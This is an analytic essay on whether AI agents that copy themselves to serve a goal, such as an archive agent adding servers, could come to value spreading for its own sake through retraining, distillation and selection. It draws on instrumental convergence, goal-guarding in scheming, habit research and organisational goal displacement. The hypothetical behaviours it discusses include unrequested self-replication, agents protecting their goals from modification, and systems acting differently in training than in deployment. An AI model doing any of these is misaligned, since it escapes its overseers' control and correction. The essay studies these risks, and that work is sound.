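# How spreading as a means could become an end in itself over generations of copying and selection

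## Spreading as a means and spreading as an end

An agent, as philosophers and AI researchers use the word, is anything that chooses its actions based on the outcomes it expects. People are agents, and so are some AI systems. An agent spreads when it makes more copies of itself, or when it gets other agents to adopt its goal or pattern of behaviour. Agents mostly spread as a means to some other goal. Over many rounds of copying, retraining and selection, though, they might come to value spreading for its own sake, and this might displace the goal the first agents were trying to achieve by spreading.

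This worry draws on two literatures. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have argued since at least 2008 that a capable agent with almost any goal has some reason to protect and multiply itself. Evolutionary biologists study a process that favours whatever leaves the most descendants. Combining these ideas suggests three claims that are easy to run together but need separate arguments: that agents will have reasons to spread, that the keenest spreaders will multiply, and that in the end there will be agents that care about nothing but spreading.

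### The archive agent

Suppose an AI agent has the job of keeping a digital archive available to readers. It runs on the same server as the files, and that server is down 5 percent of the time, or about 18 days a year. So the agent copies itself and the files to a second server. If the two servers fail independently, both are down only 0.25 percent of the time, or about 22 hours a year. A third copy reduces the yearly outage to roughly an hour, a fourth to about three minutes, and a fifth to about ten seconds.

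A lineage is the agent and all the copies and modified successors descended from it. The lineage's original goal is to keep the archive available, and copying serves that goal well at first. But the second copy prevents seventeen days of outage, while the fifth prevents three minutes and costs the same in hardware. At some point the money would do more good elsewhere, and an agent that copies only to keep the archive available stops copying.

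Its copying has instrumental value: value that something has to an agent only because it helps bring about something else. Terminal value is the value something has to an agent for its own sake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws the same line between goals that are means to an end and goals that are ends in themselves. An essay called *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes it exact with an idealised decision-maker, which has a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a function P that gives the probability of each outcome O after each action A. The decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected utility:

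EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of U(O) × P(O | A)

In the essay's example, someone's sister has pneumonia. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, and U is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. Giving her penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for not giving it. U depends only on whether she lives, so penicillin's value comes entirely from the probabilities, P. If the decision-maker came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, penicillin would lose that value even though U hadn't changed.

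The archive agent's U likewise depends only on whether readers can reach the archive, and the number of copies matters through P. If an agent values spreading for its own sake, its U depends directly on the number of copies.

This distinction gives a test for whether an agent spreads as a means or as an end. The same essay describes a shopper who is about to leave for the supermarket to buy chocolate, hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and puts down the car keys. Similarly, the archive agent might learn that a national library has permanently taken over the archive and that further copies of the agent will make no difference to any reader. An instrumental spreader, which spreads only where it expects this to serve another goal, would then stop, while a terminal spreader, which values spreading for its own sake, would continue.

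For the test to work, copying must use up resources, and the copies must have no other use. Otherwise, an archive agent that is 99.99 percent sure of the library's promise might keep copying itself to guard against the remaining doubt, while still caring only about the archive. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a similar case, in which an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on gathering resources forever to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for them.

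A habit of copying can also look like a terminal value. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes instrumental value as a planning shortcut: once B has reliably led to C, a planner can aim at B without working out the consequences again. An agent that never rechecks its shortcuts may keep copying itself long after the reason has gone. Blocking its usual way of copying would help to tell the cases apart, since an agent that valued spreading as an end would look for another way, while one acting from habit would stall.

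*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a "motivation" as a pattern inside an AI system that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result X. The paper offers this as a way to predict what the system will do, without claiming that the system contains a distinct part corresponding to the motivation. "Valuing" can have the same meaning throughout, so none of this requires a view about the inner life of machines.

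Ordinary observation can't replace the test, because both kinds of spreader copy themselves as long as servers keep failing and copies keep helping. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes a parallel point about training. An AI system that seeks influence over its later behaviour as an end and one that seeks it as a step towards some long-term goal can act identically during training and then very differently once in use.

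An agent can also value spreading in both ways at once. HKU's *Intrinsic values*, a teaching page, has the example of someone who wants to own a dog and also wants the dog as a companion, so that owning it is an end and a means together. For the archive agent this could be as simple as

U = availability of the archive + w × number of copies

where w is a positive number that sets how much each copy counts. Such an agent is a terminal spreader, even if w is tiny. It also still wants the archive to stay up.

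### Why agents with different goals have reason to spread

The same reasoning applies beyond archives. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, considers a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. An unplugged robot can't win, so it has reason to avoid being unplugged, and one protection is to replicate itself or to create "proxy agents" that promote its goal. These are the two forms of spreading, copying oneself and enlisting others. Omohundro adds that the copies should be far apart because damage tends to be local. (The archive arithmetic above also depends on this distance, because two servers on one power line do not fail independently.) Omohundro thinks each copy would still usually protect itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

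Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. As an extreme case, Bostrom considers self-replicating space probes, which could gather resources across much of the observable universe after a single successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet might find that worth doing.

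*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) judges the thesis to be now foundational to discussion of AI alignment. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the picture behind it, calling the familiar story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That objection has some force against superintelligent agents with absurd goals, but much less against the archive agent, which has a goal a librarian might set and needs only to notice that servers fail.

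*Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the idea, gives a more useful set of limits. The thesis describes a default, and particular agents can be exceptions. An agent with a bounded task and a penalty for side effects, for example, might gather no more than it needs. A strategy also has to beat the available alternatives, not just doing nothing. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you wouldn't buy it if someone else sold one for $400. Likewise, if a backup generator would cut outages more cheaply than a third server, the archive agent has no reason to make the third copy.

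The article also points out that nearly everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they have a drive to buy tickets. Similarly, convergence predicts that agents will copy themselves when copying helps, but it gives no reason to expect copying to enter their utility functions. The article does allow that some paths of development produce such extra drives. Humans are curious, for instance, whereas a pure planner would just calculate the value of each piece of information.

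If anything, instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to resist coming to value spreading as an end in itself. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to protect them from change. By this argument, an archive agent that foresaw its successors filling servers with copies no reader needed would try to prevent it. Bostrom lists exceptions. For example, an agent may do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage and will almost never affect a decision. The argument also covers only changes that the agent can foresee and stop, and developers can retrain a model without its agreement.

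### What a generation is

Generations are less clearly defined for AI systems than for animals. The simplest kind is an exact copy of the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds. Exact copying introduces no variation except through rare storage or transmission errors. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical study of whether natural selection will shape AI, Boudry and Friederich put most computer viruses in this class because they multiply at different rates but have no source of mutation. Two identical copies of a model may still behave differently because they receive different instructions, but a successor doesn't inherit that difference unless something carries it over.

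Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, produces variation. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines descent as a tree with a pretrained model at its root. Each fine-tuning run starts from a parent's weights and yields a child, and every model except the root has exactly one parent. Many such trees exist. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct children had children of their own.

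Laufer and colleagues also found that fine-tuned siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which slow, random mutation would not produce. Changes were fast and tended to go in the same direction. But the study compared descriptive text attached to the models (licences, languages, tasks), so the result concerns how developers adapt and label models and leaves open how fast anything like a goal changes. Some models on the site were also made by merging two or more others, so their ancestry forms a web rather than a tree.

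A model can also descend from another model's outputs, when a developer has one model, the teacher, generate text and trains a second model, the student, on it. The student in effect has two parents, the teacher and the model whose weights it started from. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues had a teacher with an instilled obsession, such as with cats, continue sequences of numbers, and that students trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student often shifts towards a related trait as well as the teacher's own, so training on outputs can produce variation as well as inheritance. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* ties it to LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and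 leaves the original ones unchanged.

Finally, the weights may stay fixed while a prompt or a memory passes from one running instance to the next. If the archive agent leaves notes for its successor, the notes can change at every handover if each successor rewrites them instead of copying them verbatim. A summary, for example, can omit the line that explains what the copying was for. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that channels like these will matter more as AI systems get better memory and better ways to communicate between instances, and compares the result to human culture.

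### Conversion and replacement

If most of the archive agent's descendants are terminal spreaders after many generations, this could have happened in two quite different ways.

In conversion, the motive changes within a lineage. The early agents copy themselves to help the archive, but their successors inherit the copying, keep doing it whether or not it helps the archive, and come to value copies for their own sake. In replacement, no individual changes its motive. Suppose that, of a hundred agents, ninety-nine copy themselves only when the archive benefits and one copies itself whenever it can. If that one leaves more successors than each of the others, and they behave as it does, its descendants will eventually make up most of the population, even if the ninety-nine pass on their concern for the archive perfectly to every successor.

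Biologists know this contrast well. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) called theories of the conversion type "transformational". On Lamarck's account, for example, giraffes as a species grew longer necks because each giraffe stretched its own. They called Darwin's theory "variational" because it starts from differences between individuals. Some kinds persist while others disappear, and the population changes as the proportions of each kind shift.

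Both ideas appear in discussions of AI risk, sometimes close together. In a passage on "goal drift" that it describes as its most speculative, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the process by which an instrumental goal becomes an intrinsic one "intrinsification". Soon after, it warns that competition may select for agents with certain goals, so that "fitter" goals crowd out some of the original ones. These two processes need different evidence. Conversion requires a mechanism that changes what an agent values, and it could happen in a lineage with no competitors. Replacement requires heritable differences between agents and a reproductive advantage for those that value spreading as an end. They may not have that advantage, because they may waste resources on useless copies. The mathematical conditions come later in the report.

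Conversion and replacement also need different remedies. An agent that guards its goals carefully, as Bostrom expects, protects its own line against conversion, but this does not stop a less careful line from outgrowing it. The two routes can also combine, since replacement needs a first agent that values spreading as an end in itself, and a single conversion in one branch of the lineage could produce one.

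### Spreading without a motive

A pattern can also spread very well without valuing spreading, even as a means. Livestock are a good example. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their domesticated animals make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. Cattle became so numerous because farmers bred them, favouring traits such as docility, and not because cattle wanted many descendants. Boudry and Friederich say that one can describe the genes of such animals as "selfish replicators" without implying that the animals themselves are selfish.

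The archive agent could multiply in the same way. If system administrators find it reliable and install it on every new machine, its numbers will grow without the agent choosing to copy itself. Traits can spread with even less outside help. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase ordinary text, with no instruction to pass the preference on. Training on the paraphrases raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference was transmitted even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. The number of copies is therefore poor evidence of an AI system's motive, and a measurement showing that the system can copy itself is also poor evidence on its own.

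### Keeping or losing the original goal

Displacement is the loss of the original goal's influence on behaviour, through either conversion or replacement. It does not follow automatically once terminal spreaders appear. An agent with a small w in the formula above may look after the archive faithfully for years, as long as there are servers to spare. The two goals conflict when servers are scarce and a machine can hold either the archive's files or another copy of the agent. *Instrumental convergence* describes a similar conflict in a paperclip-maker that also values resources for their own sake, and so might hold on to resources that it should be turning into paperclips.

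The original goal can also disappear without spreading becoming an end in itself. A company might buy the archive agent and retrain it to sell storage space. The agent would still copy itself, but only to increase sales, and it would stop if copies no longer brought in customers. Or the administrators might keep installing the agent out of habit, years after the archive had closed.

The national library test shows whether a lineage's agents keep copying themselves when this doesn't help the archive, but not whether the archive still matters to them. To test that, one would have to make them choose between keeping the archive online and keeping all of their copies.

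## How means become ends in people and organisations

The simplest reason to think a means can become an end is that this seems to happen in people. Philosophers' usual example is the love of money, which John Stuart Mill discussed in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill observed that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people want it for what it buys. But some come to want it for itself, and their desire to have it can grow while their desire to spend it fades. Mill explained this by association. People get so many of the things they want through money that they come to desire the money too. He thought people could come to love virtue in the same way.

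Mill held that people desire only happiness as an end, but misers seem to desire money for itself. He answered that money, once loved for itself, becomes part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a glaring contradiction because, if people want money for itself, pleasure is not the only thing they want.

Some misers may hoard because they enjoy counting coins, and would lose interest if the enjoyment stopped. For them money is still a means, though it now brings pleasure directly instead of through what it buys. A miser who would go on hoarding without the enjoyment has turned a means into an end, although an onlooker would see both kinds of miser counting coins.

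In 1886 the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt described a looser process, which he called the heterogony of ends. Actions have unplanned effects, which can supply new motives. For example, someone accepts a friend's invitation to an art show for the company, sees a painting there and wants to buy it. This needs no long history of association, and the wish for company can persist alongside the new one. But the visitor hasn't come to value accepting invitations for its own sake. Wundt's principle explains why motives multiply, but it gives no particular reason to expect a means to become an end.

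### Allport's functional autonomy

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) proposed that adult motives are "self-sustaining, contemporary systems". They grow out of earlier motives and then stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed. Many psychologists of the time instead traced every adult motive back to a few inborn instincts.

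Most of Allport's examples come from ordinary life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when high standards lose him money. A mother who never wanted her child looks after it at first because she fears the neighbours and the law, and comes to love it by doing so. Years later the child is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she sticks by him. This last example is well chosen because her original reasons for looking after him no longer apply, and the neighbours' opinion is now a reason to stop.

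Allport also cited evidence from animals. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when full. In another experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and the rats began scratching and cleaning them. A month later they were still doing this far more than other rats, though a microscope showed no irritation. A mollusc that burrows with the tide will keep up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory. In all these cases the behaviour outlasts its cause, but it would be odd to say that the mollusc values burrowing. Allport's principle covers tics, phobias and devotion to music, and only the last looks much like a terminal value.

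William McDougall, a psychologist who traced motives to instincts, had already objected to an earlier version of the idea. If practice turns activities into drives, he argued, the most practised activities should be the strongest drives, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed out of a passion for it. Allport accepted the point and narrowed the claim to skills that a person is still perfecting. Someone learning to drive a car is eager to practise, but with experience comes to use the car just to get somewhere. Art and science can hold a person's interest for life because nobody ever fully masters them.

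If Allport is right about this, whether spreading becomes an end could depend on the form it takes. Copying files soon becomes routine, so it should go back to being only a means. Recruiting is more like art or science, since there is always someone who hasn't joined.

The main objection to functional autonomy is that a present reward that the observer has missed may be sustaining the motive. Perhaps the banker finds sailing restful, or it makes him feel young. If so, the sea has gone from being a means to a wage to being a means to something else, without ever becoming an end. Allport answered a related objection from behaviourists, who suggested that hidden triggers were at work. For example, an angler in the city might want to go fishing whenever the weather resembles that of past trips. He replied that triggers leave too much to chance and don't explain why people persist through obstacles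 once a motive is aroused. His reply works against triggers but not against rewards, since people often persist through obstacles to get a reward. To settle the matter, someone would have to remove the suspected reward and see whether the motive survived.

### Taking the reward away from rats

Experimenters can do this with animals, using a procedure called outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing brings something it no longer wants. If it presses less than rats that still like the food, it was pressing for the food. If it presses just as much, something else is controlling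 the behaviour.

In the classic experiment, published in 1982, Adams let some rats press a lever for food 100 times and others 500 times. He then used lithium chloride to put both groups off the food. Afterwards, the 100-press rats pressed less, while the 500-press rats pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Psychologists took this to mean that repetition turns a purposeful action into a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever whether or not the rat wants the food.

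Longer training does not always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* suggests that some apparent habits have another explanation. In that study, hungry rats learned to press for pellets, and the researchers tested some of them when they were full. After moderate training, full rats pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets on a full stomach, and so had a chance to discover that the pellets were less appealing that way. After longer training, this experience made no difference.

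That looks like a habit, but a further experiment found that the effect depended on how often the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry, not on how often they had pressed the lever. When the researchers gave overtrained rats more experience of eating the pellets while full, they too pressed less. So the overtrained rats may have been working for food that they still overrated, which would be a hidden present reward of the kind Allport's critics had in mind.

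### Trying to produce habits in people

For years, only one experiment had found that longer training made people less sensitive to the devaluation of a reward. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys to earn two snacks, then fed them one of the snacks until they wanted no more. People with one day's training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days' training kept pressing.

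*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to produce the same effect. The last two closely repeated the 2009 experiment.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
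| Coins in a game with a prize | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

The researchers devalued outcomes by disconnecting one of the shock electrodes, removing an earpiece, announcing a stock market crash that made some coins worthless, or letting people fill up on a snack. People generally adjusted. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74 percent on the disconnected side and 2 percent on the other. But longer training made no reliable difference in any of the five experiments. In the three with rewards, the data favoured no effect of training over some effect by roughly four to one. The two avoidance experiments were inconclusive.

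As de Wit and colleagues say, this does not show that people can't form such habits. Three days is short compared with the 66 days people took on average to form a new habit in a diary study. The tasks may also have made it too easy to stay purposeful. Several offered a choice of responses, and rats that have a choice during training also stay sensitive to devaluation.

Later experiments have also mostly failed. Two other teams repeated the 2009 experiment and found no effect of longer training, but most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on. The teams concluded that one day is enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people simply still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. So they used money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost money.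 Among 107 people, longer training again had no effect, and most people behaved purposefully. Those who kept responding for the losing outcome were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the other teams' data and found that apparent habits there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

This strongly supports the hidden-reward objection, at least for behaviour in a laboratory. *Kicking the habit* (2018) had drawn a similar conclusion from some earlier experiments, finding that people whose behaviour seemed habitual knew enough about the outcomes to have been acting on that knowledge. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* used a different test, in which pressing a key began to make a reward less likely. People with three days of extra training reduced their pressing as much as everyone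 else.

At least one experiment has succeeded in producing habits through longer training. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes an app that people used on their own phones. They could open it whenever they liked to dig for gold, which was worth real money. On the third or tenth day the warehouse for the gold filled up, and opening the app then gained them nothing and cost them a little. Other researchers have found habits by making people respond very fast, though the same people act purposefully when they have more time. So people do seem to form habits, but they can often override them when they stop to think.

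### Why a habit is not yet an end

Even when there is no hidden reward, a habit that survives devaluation may not be an end in itself. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats kept pressing a lever after lithium chloride had put them off the food, just as Adams's overtrained rats did. But when the researchers let the lever deliver food again, the rats that disliked the food pressed less than the rats that liked it. If the rats that disliked the food had valued pressing for its own sake, they could have kept pressing and left the food uneaten.

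The usual test shows that an animal isn't taking account of the outcome, but it doesn't show that the animal is pursuing a new one. Blocking the usual route would help to distinguish a habit from a new goal, as it would for the archive agent, and so would measuring how much effort or discomfort the animal will accept. Habits also tend to depend on the setting. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

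An archive agent that copies itself at every restart, whether or not a copy is needed, might be like the cinema-goer. Its copying would be a nuisance, and training can produce such behaviour in models through mechanisms of its own, but the agent wouldn't be a terminal spreader unless it also sought out new ways to copy itself. Allport's mother and workman meet this standard better, because they go to some trouble and expense for what they love. However, the controlled tests studied key presses, and nobody has tested the mother and workman in this way. The experiments therefore leave open whether a means can become an end in the full sense, though ordinary life gives some reason to think it can.

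### Organisations that outlive their purpose

Sociologists have made similar claims about organisations. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. These parties had built large organisations to bring about socialism. The organisations came to own property and employ officials who depended on them for a living, and the leaders grew cautious because bold action might provoke the state into destroying what they had built. Michels concluded that organisation had changed from a means into an end. He also thought that parties seeking votes risked losing their character by taking in too mixed a group of supporters, which comes close to spreading at the expense of the original goal.

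In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), Robert Merton named this process the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". A bureaucracy needs officials to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to do so and promotes those who do, until they treat the rules as the point of the job. One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused him American citizenship because the American expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence.

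The hidden-reward objection applies here too. An official whose promotion depends on following rules has a reason to follow them even if he doesn't value them for their own sake. To find out whether the rules had become an end, one would have to reward officials for good results instead and see who still put the rules first. Michels's party officials had salaries to protect, so they may have valued the party as a means to an income. An organisation's original goal can therefore lose its influence even if nobody values the organisation as an end in itself.

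In *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills studied the American foundation that ran the March of Dimes appeals against polio. A vaccine arrived in 1955, and yearly cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957. Instead of closing, the foundation took up birth defects and arthritis in 1958. This was largely as Sills had expected, because many volunteers had become attached to the foundation itself.

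That attachment may well have been a terminal value for some of them. But the foundation also had about three thousand local chapters and was very good at raising money, and anyone who cared about sick children would have wanted to use both. An archive agent with a hundred idle copies might likewise look for another archive. Finding a new purpose suggests the organisation was still a means to something, so it is weak evidence that survival had become the end.

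The Townsend movement is a better case. It began in the 1930s as a campaign for generous old-age pensions, and it lost much of its appeal once the government introduced Social Security and the economy recovered. Sheldon Messinger, in *Organizational Transformation* (1955), found that its leaders increasingly worked to keep the organisation going, through social events and vitamin sales, and did less to campaign for pensions. But the leaders may have hoped to keep the members together until the campaign could revive.

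### Recruiting harder after a failed prophecy

The best-known claim about recruiting comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. The messages said a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue the believers. When neither came, according to the book, people who had shunned publicity began eagerly seeking converts. The book attributes this to what Festinger called cognitive dissonance. The believers had given up a great deal for a belief that had just failed, and they tried to reassure themselves by persuading others.

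If this were true, spreading would have continued, and even grown stronger, after losing its original purpose. But it would still have been a means to reassurance rather than an end in itself, so a believer who could get the same comfort another way would have had no need to recruit.

But it is probably not true. For *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) went through Festinger's papers, some of them newly unsealed, and found plenty of recruiting before the flood date. As early as April 1954, Martin was recording messages that told her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a doctor and leading follower, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, none of them printed the letter, but a magazine did that September. The researchers' own notes describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to win over five teenage boys.

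The book also treats similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who came to the door selling cemetery plots, and the book counts this as part of a quiet period. An air force sergeant who visited on 18 December got an hour and a half, and the book uses his visit to illustrate how much energy the group was putting into winning converts.

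After the flood failed to arrive, the group contacted newspapers for a few days. But on Christmas Day one of the paid observers saw no sign of a recruitment process, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her followers later published twenty-four volumes of her teachings, none of which defends or describes the prediction.

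The researchers had also helped shape events. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority. On the night of the failure he openly doubted Martin's explanation, walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote a new message saying that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. The group gave this message to the press.

Kelly goes further and accuses the researchers of knowingly misrepresenting what happened. The evidence for the earlier recruiting is very good, since much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. The evidence that belief died out is less direct. It rests partly on what people later left unsaid, and Kelly found no record of Laughead formally recanting. The group's attitude to reporters did change, but Kelly suggests this was because members had been busy preparing to leave the planet and now wanted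 to answer the mockery. Studies of other groups also support Kelly's account. Hardyck and Braden reported in 1962 that a Pentecostal group had not started recruiting after its prophecy failed, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates hurt recruitment.

On this evidence, Martin's followers look like instrumental spreaders. They recruited while they thought people needed saving from a flood, and stopped soon after the flood didn't come.

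### Conversion or selection among organisations

The organisations that people study are mostly the ones that lasted, so organisations can seem to come to value their own survival even if none of them changed what it valued. For example, suppose a hundred charities each achieve their purpose, and ninety close while ten find something else to do. Fifty years later, all the charities still operating will have outlived their original purpose, but those ten may have been unusual from the start.

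Kelly finds this bias in research on failed prophecies. One influential review argued that such failures tend to strengthen religious groups, and gave five examples of groups that survived. According to Kelly, two of those groups broke up at once, one lost most of its strength, and the fate of another cannot be verified. Groups that collapse are hard to find afterwards, so the survivors look typical. The same caution applies to Michels's claim that organisation in general becomes an end, because a party that risked everything for socialism and lost might not have survived for him to study.

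To replace other spreaders, terminal spreaders must leave more successors, and surviving in this way is only part of that. A charity that refuses to close leaves no successors unless it founds branches or others imitate it. The mother in Allport's example doesn't need successors, because she is one person whose motives changed over time. The polio foundation was also the same organisation before and after the vaccine, so competition between charities can't explain its change of purpose, though it may help to explain why the foundation is famous.

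Selection can also work inside an organisation. Suppose that a party's most committed socialists resign in disgust at its caution, while people who enjoy committee work stay and choose their successors. After twenty years the party might mainly pursue its own growth, even if no member had changed their mind. Michels thought that office changed the people who held it, and he may have been right, but a party's conduct would look much the same whether its members had changed or been replaced. To tell which had happened, a researcher would need to know what the same members wanted when they joined and twenty years later.

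## How copying and retraining can keep the behaviour and lose the reason

In AI lineages, spreading can change from a means into an end in a way that is mostly not possible for people and organisations. Each time developers retrain an agent, or one agent hands its work to another, the behaviour might carry over without the reason for it.

Suppose the archive agent follows a rule: make another copy only if this will help keep the archive available. Now suppose that servers fail so often during training that another copy always helps. An agent that checks whether copying will help and an agent that copies without checking will then do the same things and earn the same reward. Training adjusts a model according to how well its outputs score, and the scores do not favour keeping the check.

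### The argument from disuse

*The goal-guarding hypothesis*, part of Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An altruist with no interest in bricks agrees to stack them in a desert for a million years, in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes. As the altruist works, a machine adjusts their brain, making them more likely to repeat what they did when the stacking goes better than expected, and less likely when it goes worse. Carlsmith doubts that the altruist's values would survive this, even though someone already trying to stack bricks as well as possible would seem to need only more skill. The altruist might come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at bad brickwork, and might even lose interest in the good causes.

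The doubt rests on the idea that skills and values overlap. A bricklayer's skill at noticing a crooked row is partly an ability to see it and partly a dislike of it, so a process that strengthens one may strengthen the other. If an agent's goals were separate from its skills, training could improve the skills without changing the goals.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the same idea to AI systems that seek reward only as a step towards a long-term goal. Such a system may never need to do anything in training except get reward. Its other tendencies might then weaken and disappear, leaving a system that seeks reward for its own sake. According to *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the system needs some extra circuitry to make it seek selection only while this serves its goal. If training never uses that circuitry,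 the system may in effect lose its original reason for seeking selection.

These essays are about reward and influence. Their argument applies to copying only if training rewards copying or regularly requires it. If the archive agent rarely copies itself in training, the copying behaviour could fade along with the condition.

Disuse might remove the condition in two ways. The first is that checking takes computation the agent could use for its task, so training may favour agents that skip it. Carlsmith estimates how much computation for a model that takes up to 10,000 sequential steps to process an input. If the reasoning from the goal to the means takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1 percent of the computation. Carlsmith says a difference that small could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as how early the developers stop training.

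The other is drift. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that if an AI system behaves well in training so that it can make paperclips later, training could change its goal from paperclips to staples without affecting its score. Similarly, the archive agent might come to copy itself for the sake of a different collection. It would have lost its original goal but would still be copying as a means, so drift would not necessarily make spreading an end in itself.

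Copying itself would become the goal mainly because that is simpler. An agent that values copies directly doesn't have to work out what they are for. Carlsmith also suggests that someone with a passion for stacking bricks would probably do it better than an equally clever person doing it for the money, but calls this speculative and gives it little weight.

Conversion could also be partial. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an animal rights activist with a similar machine attached works on a factory farm for decades to earn money for donations. The activist might stop caring much about the animals in the shed but still give the money away. Similarly, an archive agent might come to like copies a little but keep looking after the archive. Carlsmith guesses that goals would change more in training that leaves little room for imperfect performance.

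### What could preserve the condition

Exact copying can't turn spreading from a means into an end, because each copy still spreads only when doing so serves another goal. That change requires retraining, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or a hand-off that loses information.

A condition can survive retraining even if nothing uses it. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so unused weights gradually fade. But with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes only one part in 100,000, and an unused weight takes about 69,000 steps to halve. After a fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps, it would still have 97 percent of its size. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, although the weights it adds can override them. The greater danger is probably that the agent could lose the condition while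 learning something else, because few weights serve only one purpose.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that even after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, existing models still behave much as their earlier training on text would suggest. One reason is that they never try some of the tricks that would have brought more reward. But the essay expects this inheritance to fade under heavier training, and the tendency of means to become ends to persist. If that is right, the behaviour of existing models is weaker evidence about a lineage that goes through many more rounds of training.

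A capable agent might not need a stored condition. Each time it considered copying itself, it could work out whether another copy would help the archive, using the same planning it uses for repairs and backups. Its other decisions would keep that planning in use, and its goal would play a part in every decision to copy.

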